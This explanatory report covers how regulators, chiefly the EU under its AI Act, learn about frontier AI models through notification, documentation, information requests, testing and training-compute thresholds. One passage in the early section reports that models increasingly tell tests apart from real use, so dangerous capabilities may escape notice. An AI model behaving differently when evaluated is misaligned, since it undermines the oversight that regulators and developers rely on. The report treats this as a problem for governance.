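# How regulators obtain information about frontier AI models: notification before release, documentation, information requests and testing

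## What a regulator needs to know about a frontier model, and four ways to find out

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, writing software or operating a computer. Few companies can afford to build a frontier model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The report also gives a reason why governments want to watch these models: in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new releases because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

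A regulator relies on a model's developer, the company that trains and releases it, for most of what it knows about the model. The regulator mainly needs to know the model's training compute and capabilities. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or calculations on numbers with decimals, used to make the model. Capabilities are what the model can do when tested with suitable tools, prompts and effort.

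The EU AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, puts the most advanced general-purpose models in a special class called "models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an imperfect proxy for capability but use it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. Developers can also estimate it long before anyone knows what the model can do.

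### What there is to know at each stage

A developer has to set aside chips and time before training a frontier model. EU legislators therefore reasoned in *Recital 112* of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, that a developer can know before training ends whether its model will cross a compute threshold. The Commission goes further and expects developers to estimate training compute before the main training run starts. At this point, the model's capabilities can only be forecast. A developer can extrapolate from smaller models to predict scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and the Commission will consider such forecasts if the developer argues that its model will fall short of the frontier.

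The large pre-training run comes next and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It uses huge amounts of text, images and other data to adjust the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The developer can now replace its compute forecast with a figure from its own records. Later training adds to this figure, so the Commission asks developers whose first estimate fell below the threshold to keep tracking the total.

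In post-training the developer refines this base model, for instance by training it on chosen examples or by rewarding good answers, and alternates between refinement and testing until the results meet its specifications. Developers and others learn much of what they know about the model's capabilities at this stage. Training compute also becomes a poorer guide to those capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer while it answers. A count of training compute largely leaves out the second kind of gain, because that computation happens after training. It also largely leaves out the effect of scaffolding, the extra software that lets a model plan ahead and use tools.

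Developers mostly learn what a model can do by testing it, so a capability that nobody has thought to test for may go unmeasured for some time. Test results can also overstate or understate a model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues write that models are often less useful in practice than their benchmark scores suggest, and that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could escape notice before release.

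A developer can use a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) groups the facts about this internal use under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Outsiders see almost none of this information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a regulator normally starts by deciding whether an activity falls within its jurisdiction, which it cannot do for a model it has never heard of. Whether the EU Act covers a model that stays in-house is disputed, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out readings on both sides. The position is clearer for a model with systemic risk that the developer later releases, because the duty to assess and reduce its risks also applies during development.

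In EU terms, release is "placing on the market", which means first making the model available in the EU, whether through an online interface, a download or a physical copy. From then on, customers and independent researchers can try the model, and some of what they find will reach the regulator without the developer's help. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies. Developers also go on training a model and connecting it to new tools after release, so a test result from launch day may describe a version that no longer exists. The Commission treats all such later work by the same developer as part of one model's lifecycle, and the developer has to keep its documentation up to date throughout.

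### Why the developer knows more

Regulators of cars, drugs and chemicals met this problem long before AI. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, analyse it as a strategic game between a regulator and an industry. Firms learn about the hazards of their products in the normal course of business, from their own tests, from complaints and from owning the production process. A government that tries to reproduce this knowledge usually spends more and learns less. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to show that cigarette makers were adding nicotine, its chemists ran hundreds of tests and found nothing useful. The agency learned much more from informants and the companies' own patent applications. A regulator of frontier AI is probably in a worse position than those chemists, who could at least buy cigarettes in a shop, because nobody sells a model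 that is still in training.

Firms also have a reason to withhold information, since anything one firm reveals may help the regulator write stricter rules for all of them. Coglianese and colleagues illustrate this with two firms. If both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 10. If only one talks, it gets 8 and the silent firm gets 0. If both talk, each gets 6. Both firms do best when neither talks, so both stay silent.

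The payoffs change if firm B would gain from new rules, perhaps because they would cost its rival more. B now gets 11 if it alone talks, and if both talk, A gets 4 and B gets 6. B does better by talking whatever A does (11 against 10 if A is silent, 6 against 0 if A talks). A can predict this, so it talks too and gets 4 instead of 0. Both firms end up worse off than if both had stayed silent, and the regulator gets its information.

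The practical advice is to look for a firm like B, or to create one by changing the payoffs. S.C. Johnson was such a firm in the 1970s. It had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier. When it announced that it would stop using chlorofluorocarbons, the propellants that damage the ozone layer, in its aerosol cans, officials learned that a ban was feasible.

AI companies differ in their willingness to open up as well. In The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, a news report from May 2026, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model on its own initiative, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not yet led to access. The report leaves the companies' motives open, so it would be rash to read the payoffs off their behaviour. The Commission, for its part, has been adjusting the payoffs. It has told companies that sign its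 Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for complying with the AI Act, to expect more trust, and non-signatories to expect more requests for information, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Compelling firms to disclose information solves only part of the problem. Coglianese and colleagues point out that burdensome demands for information are politically unpopular, and that officials must already know enough to ask the right question, because firms seldom volunteer more than it covers. Officials also struggle to tell a complete answer from a partial one. When the US Environmental Protection Agency offered a five-year amnesty to companies that had failed to hand in studies on toxic substances, the companies produced 11,000 studies.

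A firm may also avoid looking for bad news if it expects the news to bring costly obligations. This problem seems especially serious for AI. Cigarette makers could hide what they knew about nicotine, but an AI developer may never have run the test that would reveal a danger. It could then answer a demand for existing documents honestly and have nothing to hand over. The EU Act partly addresses this by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to carry out model evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's capabilities or safeguards.

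### Four legal routes

A regulator's legal routes to information differ in who starts the exchange and in whether the regulator receives a description of the model or access to it.

A notification duty requires the developer to tell the regulator, without being asked, once a model meets a condition set in law, such as a compute threshold. The notification is a statement, usually a short one.

A documentation duty also requires the developer to act without being asked, by writing a record of the model's design, training and testing. In the EU, the developer must keep its technical documentation ready and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models. Signatories of the Code of Practice also send the AI Office a Model Report on safety and security for each of their most advanced models.

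The regulator initiates a request for information, and the developer answers in words. Article 91 of the AI Act (European Commission consolidated text) requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information the Commission wants, the deadline, and the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

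A power to test lets the regulator demand access to the model itself. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may ask for access through an API (an interface through which one program uses another) or by other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

A developer can also offer access without any legal duty to do so, as OpenAI did in May 2026. Such offers matter in practice. At that time, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly, but no EU authority had.

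The information a regulator can get by each route depends on the stage of the model's life. A notification sent before training can include a good estimate of compute but little reliable information about capabilities. Testing can show capabilities directly, but only once there is a trained model.

### Notification is not approval

A duty to notify differs from a licensing requirement, such as the rule that a drug company must submit its trial data to the FDA and may not market the drug until the agency approves it. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will. The notification leads to a classification of the model. The developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument,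 but the article does not require the developer to delay release until the Commission decides.

Notice is still useful. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep their ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that without visibility into AI development, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Recital 112 gives a more modest purpose for notice, to help the AI Office anticipate releases and start talking to developers early, especially those who plan to release a model as open source.

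The power to stop a model comes from other provisions. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the Commission has been able to require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model since 2 August 2026, but that it prefers to try technical dialogue with them first. To block a release, officials would have to build a case under those powers in the time between notification and release.

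Requiring approval would give a regulator more leverage, since the developer would need its permission, but it would not guarantee that the developer was candid. Coglianese and colleagues recount that Eli Lilly left overseas deaths out of its application to market the drug Oraflex, which reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States before the company withdrew it.

### Who holds which route

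Only the EU has all four routes in a single law written for general-purpose models. California's SB-53 works mainly through publication. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that developers must publish a transparency report before or at release. They must also send catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025).

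New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new state office rulemaking authority, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). The statement identifies the developer and is not an application for permission.

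South Korea's entries are based on its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. China's entries are based on its 2023 measures for generative AI, which apply to services offered to the public. These measures come closest to requiring approval, because the provider must complete a filing before launch. The table leaves out general investigative powers, such as the US Federal Trade Commission's authority to issue subpoenas.

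| Jurisdiction | Notification | Documentation | Request for information | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US federal government | No statutory duty | No statutory duty | No AI-specific power | Voluntary |
| California | Public report by release | Public framework, risk assessments | No AI-specific power | No |
| New York (from 2027) | Developer's disclosure statement | Published safety documents | Depends on future rules | No |
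| UK | No statutory duty | No statutory duty | No AI-specific power | Voluntary |
| South Korea | No separate duty | Safety results to ministry | Yes | On-site inspection |
| China | Filing before public launch | Security assessment | Yes | During filing |

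## Estimating training compute and setting the threshold that triggers a duty

The EU, California, New York and South Korea all use training compute to decide which models their strictest rules cover. A developer can calculate the figure by multiplying a few numbers, based on either the chips it used or the size of the model and its training data. Deciding which computation to count is harder, and deciding what can be inferred about the model from the total is harder still.

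### From chips or from model size

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the number of seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 50,000 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, and the run achieves 40% utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the training compute is

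50,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

Together, the chips perform about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day. The run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 6 and 10^26 on day 58.

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s, and xAI had a cluster of 100,000 by July 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's in-house science service. Large training runs usually last two to four months.

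Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate from outside. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish, and language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of peak speed. The example run comes to 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% and 2.3 × 10^26 at 60%, so someone who knew only the number of chips and the length of the run could not tell whether the model had passed 10^26. The developer can tell, because it measures the speed of its own run.

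The other method starts from the model's parameters (its weights, more or less) and the number of tokens it trains on. A token is a small chunk of data, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. If the example model has 1 trillion parameters and trains on 26 trillion tokens, this gives

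6 × 10^12 × 26 × 10^12 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP,

which matches the hardware estimate.

In practice the two methods agree less closely, and when Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Some of the gap comes from simplifications in the formula, which leaves out the extra computation needed to process long texts. This omission usually makes little difference. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 and a more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25.

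Using the wrong number of parameters is a bigger mistake. Many models have a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only some of the parameters for each token, and only the active ones belong in the formula. If the example model used a tenth of its trillion parameters for each token, its training compute would fall to 1.6 × 10^25 operations. That is still above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but far below California's.

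The hardware method counts everything the chips did, whatever the training technique, and reveals little about the model's design. But it cannot easily separate two jobs that shared the same chips, and it misses computation on someone else's hardware, such as when a developer pays to use another company's model to generate training data. The model-size method can assign operations to each phase of training, but it requires details that developers often treat as trade secrets. Erben and colleagues lean towards the hardware method for regulation. They would still make developers report both figures and take the geometric mean, partly because a large gap between the two would suggest that something was missing.

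### What the EU counts

The European Commission lets developers choose either method. Its guidelines of July 2025 are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. For the systemic-risk threshold, the general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, before and after release, including post-training as well as the main pre-training run. The first estimate is due before pre-training, so the developer in the worked example would know well before day 6 that it was going to pass 10^25.

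The computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has produced, also counts unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes data that the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the European Commission wants the developer to count the computation for all 100, since all of them were needed to find those 10.

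This rule can greatly change a compute estimate. Erben and colleagues work through the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go. It generated training data by playing against itself and searching through possible moves. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the result took about 10^11, so a count limited to the training step would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Reinforcement learning for language models, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, raises the same problem. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens misses the rejected attempts if it is applied only to the tokens that the model finally trains on.

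The Commission excludes computation that does not contribute directly to the model. Developers need not count safety tests, failed experiments, or research runs that produced only knowledge for their staff. They can also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores another model's answers during training.

The most important exclusion is probably the one for distillation, which means training a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "parent". The student's total does not include the computation used to train the parent. Suppose the developer in the worked example uses its trillion-parameter model to generate 500 billion tokens, then trains a 30-billion-parameter student on them. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 10^24 FLOP, and training the student takes another 9 × 10^22. The student's total is about 1.1 × 10^24,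 roughly a ninth of the systemic-risk threshold, even though its parent's total is sixteen times the threshold.

Merging models can lead to the opposite error. If a developer combines the weights of two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the European Commission adds the two figures, so the merged model exceeds 10^25 FLOP even though neither original model did. Erben and colleagues warn that the merged model's capabilities will not grow in proportion to this total.

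The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. Chips perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. If the example developer switched to 8-bit numbers and kept the same utilisation, the run would pass 10^25 operations on day 3.

An estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement, and the developer has to record its assumptions. This margin matters for a model near a threshold but not for one at 1.6 × 10^26. A developer could honestly report 7.7 × 10^24 for a model that used 10^25. Because the two methods differ by more than 30% on average, the choice between them could also determine whether a borderline model counts as posing systemic risk.

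### When someone else modifies the model

Many companies train an existing model further for their own purposes. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if it changes the model significantly. As a rule of thumb, a change is significant if it takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. If the original model poses systemic risk, the new model is presumed to pose it too.

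For the model in the worked example, a third of the original training compute is about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Another company could therefore use five times the EU's systemic-risk threshold on further training without reaching the limit. If that company does not know how much compute the original took and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about sixteen times lower. A developer that keeps its training compute secret may therefore expose its customers to a stricter rule.

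The European Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third limit for now. Its *General FAQ* presents this as a way to spare most companies that fine-tune models, which means training them a little further on selected examples. But a little further training can change a model a lot. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary, describes institutions whose fine-tuning quickly had a material effect on a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the original compute. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small model's score on a standard set of school maths problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that took about 2% of its original training compute. The one-third rule would also miss a similar jump in a more dangerous skill.

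### The thresholds in law

| Jurisdiction | Threshold (FLOP) | What it marks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10^23 | General-purpose model, if it can generate language, or images or video from text | Commission guidelines, 2025 |
| EU | 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | In force |
| California (SB-53) | 10^26 | Frontier model | In force |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 10^26 | Frontier model | From January 2027 |
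| South Korea | 10^26 | AI system with added safety duties | In force |
| US federal, Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data | Duty to report to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US federal, AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Model subject to export controls | Abandoned May 2025 |

The EU's lower threshold of 10^23 only indicates which models count as general-purpose. The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure after concluding that the smaller models it had used as examples were academic research projects that the Act was not meant to cover. A model above 10^23 can still fall outside the category if it does only one thing, such as transcribing speech. For models below the systemic-risk class, the count includes only computation that directly adjusts the weights.

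The threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably reflects the most advanced models when legislators were drafting the Act. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold. It estimates that xAI trained Grok-3, released two years later, with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 46 times the threshold.

Outsiders have to estimate how many models exceed each threshold, because most developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 as of May 2025. Epoch AI's list of publicly known models above 10^25, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22.

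Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP. Based on the trend at the time, Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (plausibly between 10 and 80) and more than 200 by 2030. These projections cover only notable models and count a base model and its later post-trained versions as one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

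A threshold that covered a few exceptional models in 2023 will soon cover a hundred or more, most of them well behind the frontier. If the AI Office has to examine each one, it will have less time for the models that could do something new.

### How well compute tracks capability

The best argument for using compute is that the figure is available before there is a model to test. Compute is also easy to check. A start-up with a small budget can rule itself out by multiplying a few numbers, without running any capability tests. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP has also been expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on comments suggesting that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The threshold therefore mostly covers companies that can afford lawyers and safety staff.

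Training compute also correlates with capability. Erben and colleagues present data on 231 language models showing that those trained with more compute consistently predicted text better. They add that compute is hard to game, because a developer that cuts it to avoid regulation will usually end up with a weaker model.

Better algorithms and data weaken the link between training compute and capability over time. Each year developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability, so a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP today can do more than one trained with just over that amount in 2023. Developers have tended to use these gains to train still larger models, and training compute at the frontier grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Compute has therefore remained a decent way to identify the current leading models, but it is a much worse way to identify every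 model that has reached a fixed level of danger.

Much of the disagreement about thresholds is over whether a regulator should aim to catch every model with a given capability or to see new capabilities when they first appear. For the first aim, it would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved, which would cover a growing number of small and old models, while for the second it would have to keep raising the threshold. Erben and colleagues favour the second aim and suggest concentrating on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

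Even at the frontier, post-training has made total training compute less informative about what a model can do. Erben and colleagues estimate that one important stage of post-training for Llama 3.1 405B, fine-tuning on examples, took only about 1% as much computation as pre-training. For DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, post-training took about 20% of the total and brought disproportionately large gains. Erben and colleagues also find that compute predicts a model's average score across many tasks fairly well, but predicts its performance on any single task poorly. This seems a serious weakness for a regulator, which cares less about average ability than about whether a model can do a few specific things, such as help a novice make a biological weapon.

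When a developer has not disclosed its training compute, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. In a check on models with known compute, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, because their scores partly reflect the computation they do while answering, which makes the scores a weaker guide to training compute.

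*Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, raises a different objection. It warns that compute thresholds could lock in particular technologies and business models while failing to capture the true level of risk. Such an effect might appear in the use of distillation, which the EU's counting rules already favour over training a large model from scratch.

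These objections are strong reasons not to treat compute as the final judgment on a model. They matter less if compute is only a first filter and the regulator can correct the results. Under EU law, a developer can object to a classification, and the Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk class. The latter is hard in practice, because the developer of such a model has no duty to notify anyone and the Commission first has to find out what the model can do.

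### Other triggers, and the argument over 10^25

California also considers company size, applying its heaviest duties only to frontier model developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Revenue is easier to audit than training compute and does not depend on how a company trains its models. But revenue alone would be a poor trigger, because a well-funded laboratory with no product could build a frontier model while earning almost nothing, and many large companies never train one.

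Capability is the more obvious alternative to compute, and it is already the legal test in the EU. The AI Act defines the systemic-risk class by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and uses compute only to presume that a model has them. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the science service that commissioned the work by Erben and colleagues, published five companion studies on topics including how to identify high-impact capabilities, how to use safety benchmarks, and whether a model's reach should count. All of these could improve the classification of a finished model, but none can replace compute as an early trigger.

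The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26. They argue that the present threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that it would leave the regulator's staff with too many models to oversee. But only two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, one of the largest models of its day, is listed at 6.4 × 10^25 and would have fallen outside the presumption.

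A threshold could also move automatically. Erben and colleagues consider, for example, setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run, which would have put it at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP after Grok-3. This would keep pace with the frontier, but a developer planning a run could not be sure where the threshold would be when the run finished, and a leading company could shift it by choosing what to disclose. Fixed reviews once or twice a year would be more predictable, although companies might time their training around them. Erben and colleagues tentatively favour continuous assessment by a permanent expert body.

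Efforts to revise the threshold have moved slowly. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, also supported a revision. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year and gave lower priority to further work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that two months later the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though tens of models were expected to pass 10^25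 in the coming months.

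## Notifying the regulator before a model is released

Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer must submit a short notice about each model that passes the compute threshold. Between 2023 and 2025, the United States drafted a rule that would have required quarterly reports and answers to follow-up questions, but abandoned it before it took effect. China instead ties its filing requirement to the launch of a public service.

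### The two-week clock

Article 52, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission, and this period usually starts before training does. According to Recital 112, developers should know in advance whether they will cross the threshold, and under the Commission's guidelines the period starts as soon as the estimate made before the large pre-training run exceeds it. Suppose the developer in the worked example (50,000 chips for 90 days, about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP) settles its plan 30 days before the run begins. It should then notify the Commission at least 16 days before the run. If the period started only when the run crossed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, on day 6, the developer could wait until day 20, when the chips would have performed about 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

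The notification deadline is harder to determine for models near the threshold. Under the guidelines, a developer should give notice once it can reasonably foresee that its model is likely to pass the threshold. A developer might plan to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then spend months on reinforcement learning that slowly raises the total. The two weeks run from the day the developer knew the model would cross the threshold, which an outsider would struggle to identify without reading the company's internal plans.

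The article can also cover models below the compute threshold, because the legal test is capability, and a very efficient developer might match the most advanced models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines are narrower, because they tie the duty to notify to the presumption that a model has such capabilities. For now they list only two triggers: passing 10^25 FLOP, or modifying a systemic-risk model so heavily that the modifier becomes the provider of a new one. On that reading, the efficient developer does not have to notify the Commission before the Commission finds the model itself.

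### What the notice has to show

The article requires the developer to provide the information needed to demonstrate that the model meets the condition. Under the guidelines, the developer gives its estimate of training compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and describes how it arrived at the estimate, including any approximations. In the worked example, the notice could consist of the figure 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and a paragraph on the number of chips, days of training and utilisation. The second significant figure adds little information because the Commission accepts an error of 30%.

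Developers send the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform they also use to submit serious incident reports and Model Reports, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The law firm Paul, Weiss reads the Commission's guidance as expecting a second notice if the figures have changed by the end of training. A second notice would be useful because the first gives planned figures.

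A plain notice need not contain a benchmark score, a safety test or a release date.

### Arguing that the model poses no systemic risk

A developer that disputes its model's classification attaches its argument to the notice. Usually it will argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models despite the compute used to train it. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

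The guidelines also allow a developer to accept that its model is among the most advanced and still argue that it poses no systemic risk. But the developer cannot use the most obvious argument, that safeguards make the model safe. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, training it to refuse such requests does not change its classification. The Commission treats the safeguards as part of the developer's duty to reduce the risk.

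The Commission strongly advises a developer that contests its model's classification to supply, besides benchmark results or forecasts, the model's architecture, its number of parameters, the amount and treatment of its training data, its training techniques, the tools it will use and the length of text it can handle. Through notification alone, the Commission therefore learns far more about these models, which their developers consider less advanced, than about models whose developers accept the classification.

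The standard for these arguments changes over time, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A developer with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP probably has a reasonable case by now, while one at 1.6 × 10^26 would need strong evidence that something had gone wrong in training. In principle, this makes it less of a problem that the threshold dates from 2023. But the Commission has to assess each model separately and give each developer a reasoned decision, which could become a lot of work if the number of models above 10^25 FLOP grows as forecast.

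Before rejecting an argument, the Commission sends the developer a draft of the decision, hears its response and gives it access to the file. The article sets no deadline for the decision, and the developer has to meet its obligations until the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the obligations end on the day it informs the developer. The developer has to notify again if the facts change substantially, or if it learns that the information it gave was seriously incomplete or wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

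### When no notice comes

If the Commission learns of a model that a developer should have reported, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the developer. The obligations then apply from when the model met the condition, so a developer cannot delay them by failing to report it.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the model never triggered the duty to notify. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. It applies criteria in an annex to the Act, including the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The developer's obligations then begin only when the Commission informs it of the designation. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and can ask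 again after another six months.

The Commission can use either power only if it learns about the model in some other way. It can easily learn about a chatbot with millions of users, but it is very hard to find out about a model still in training, when a notice would be most useful. The incentive to report was also weak at first, because the duty took effect on 2 August 2025 but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's answer on enforcement.

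Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, sixteen months after the duty to notify began, no list appears to be public. The Commission also does not seem to have said how many notices it has received. In its answer on enforcement, it says only that the AI Office has been receiving information from developers since 2025.

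There may be innocent reasons for the delay. Naming an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans, and developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But the list would help companies that want to train someone else's model further. They need to know whether the original poses systemic risk, because they may inherit the heavier obligations. Outside researchers could also check the list for missing well-known models. Without it, nobody outside the Commission can easily tell whether a developer has failed to report.

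### The American scheme, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set up broader reporting. It covered "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to make developers report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attack. Developers also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

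The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries that support national defence. This is why it gave military reasons for the proposed rule, published on 11 September in the Federal Register (2024). The department argued that the government needed to know whether arms makers would have enough good models to build into their products, whether those models were reliable, and what adversaries might do with them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was in charge, also presented the reports as a way to ensure that the technology met high standards of safety and could withstand cyberattacks.

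The bureau had already sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 to the companies it believed were developing such models. The proposed rule would have made this reporting quarterly. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would have emailed the bureau about any training run of more than 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct in the following six months.

After receiving the email, the bureau would send the company questions on the subjects listed in the executive order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If the notice or the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification, and could ask for more time. A company that stopped training such models would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

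This calendar could give the government earlier notice than the EU's deadline would if a run is planned well in advance. If the developer in the worked example planned in early April to start on 1 August, it would report the run on 15 April, three and a half months ahead. The calendar would work badly for sudden decisions. If the developer made the same plan on 20 July, it would not have to report it until 15 October, about two weeks before the end of the 90-day run, whereas the EU would expect notice by 3 August.

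The rule also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 operations per second and connections between machines faster than 300 gigabits per second. Reaching that peak would take about 100,000 of the chips in the worked example. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. From these reports, the government would have learned who could train a frontier model quickly, including cloud companies that rent chips to others. The developer in the example would have had to report its training run but not its cluster, which has half the necessary speed.

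The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024 and put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared this equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of work for one full-time employee.

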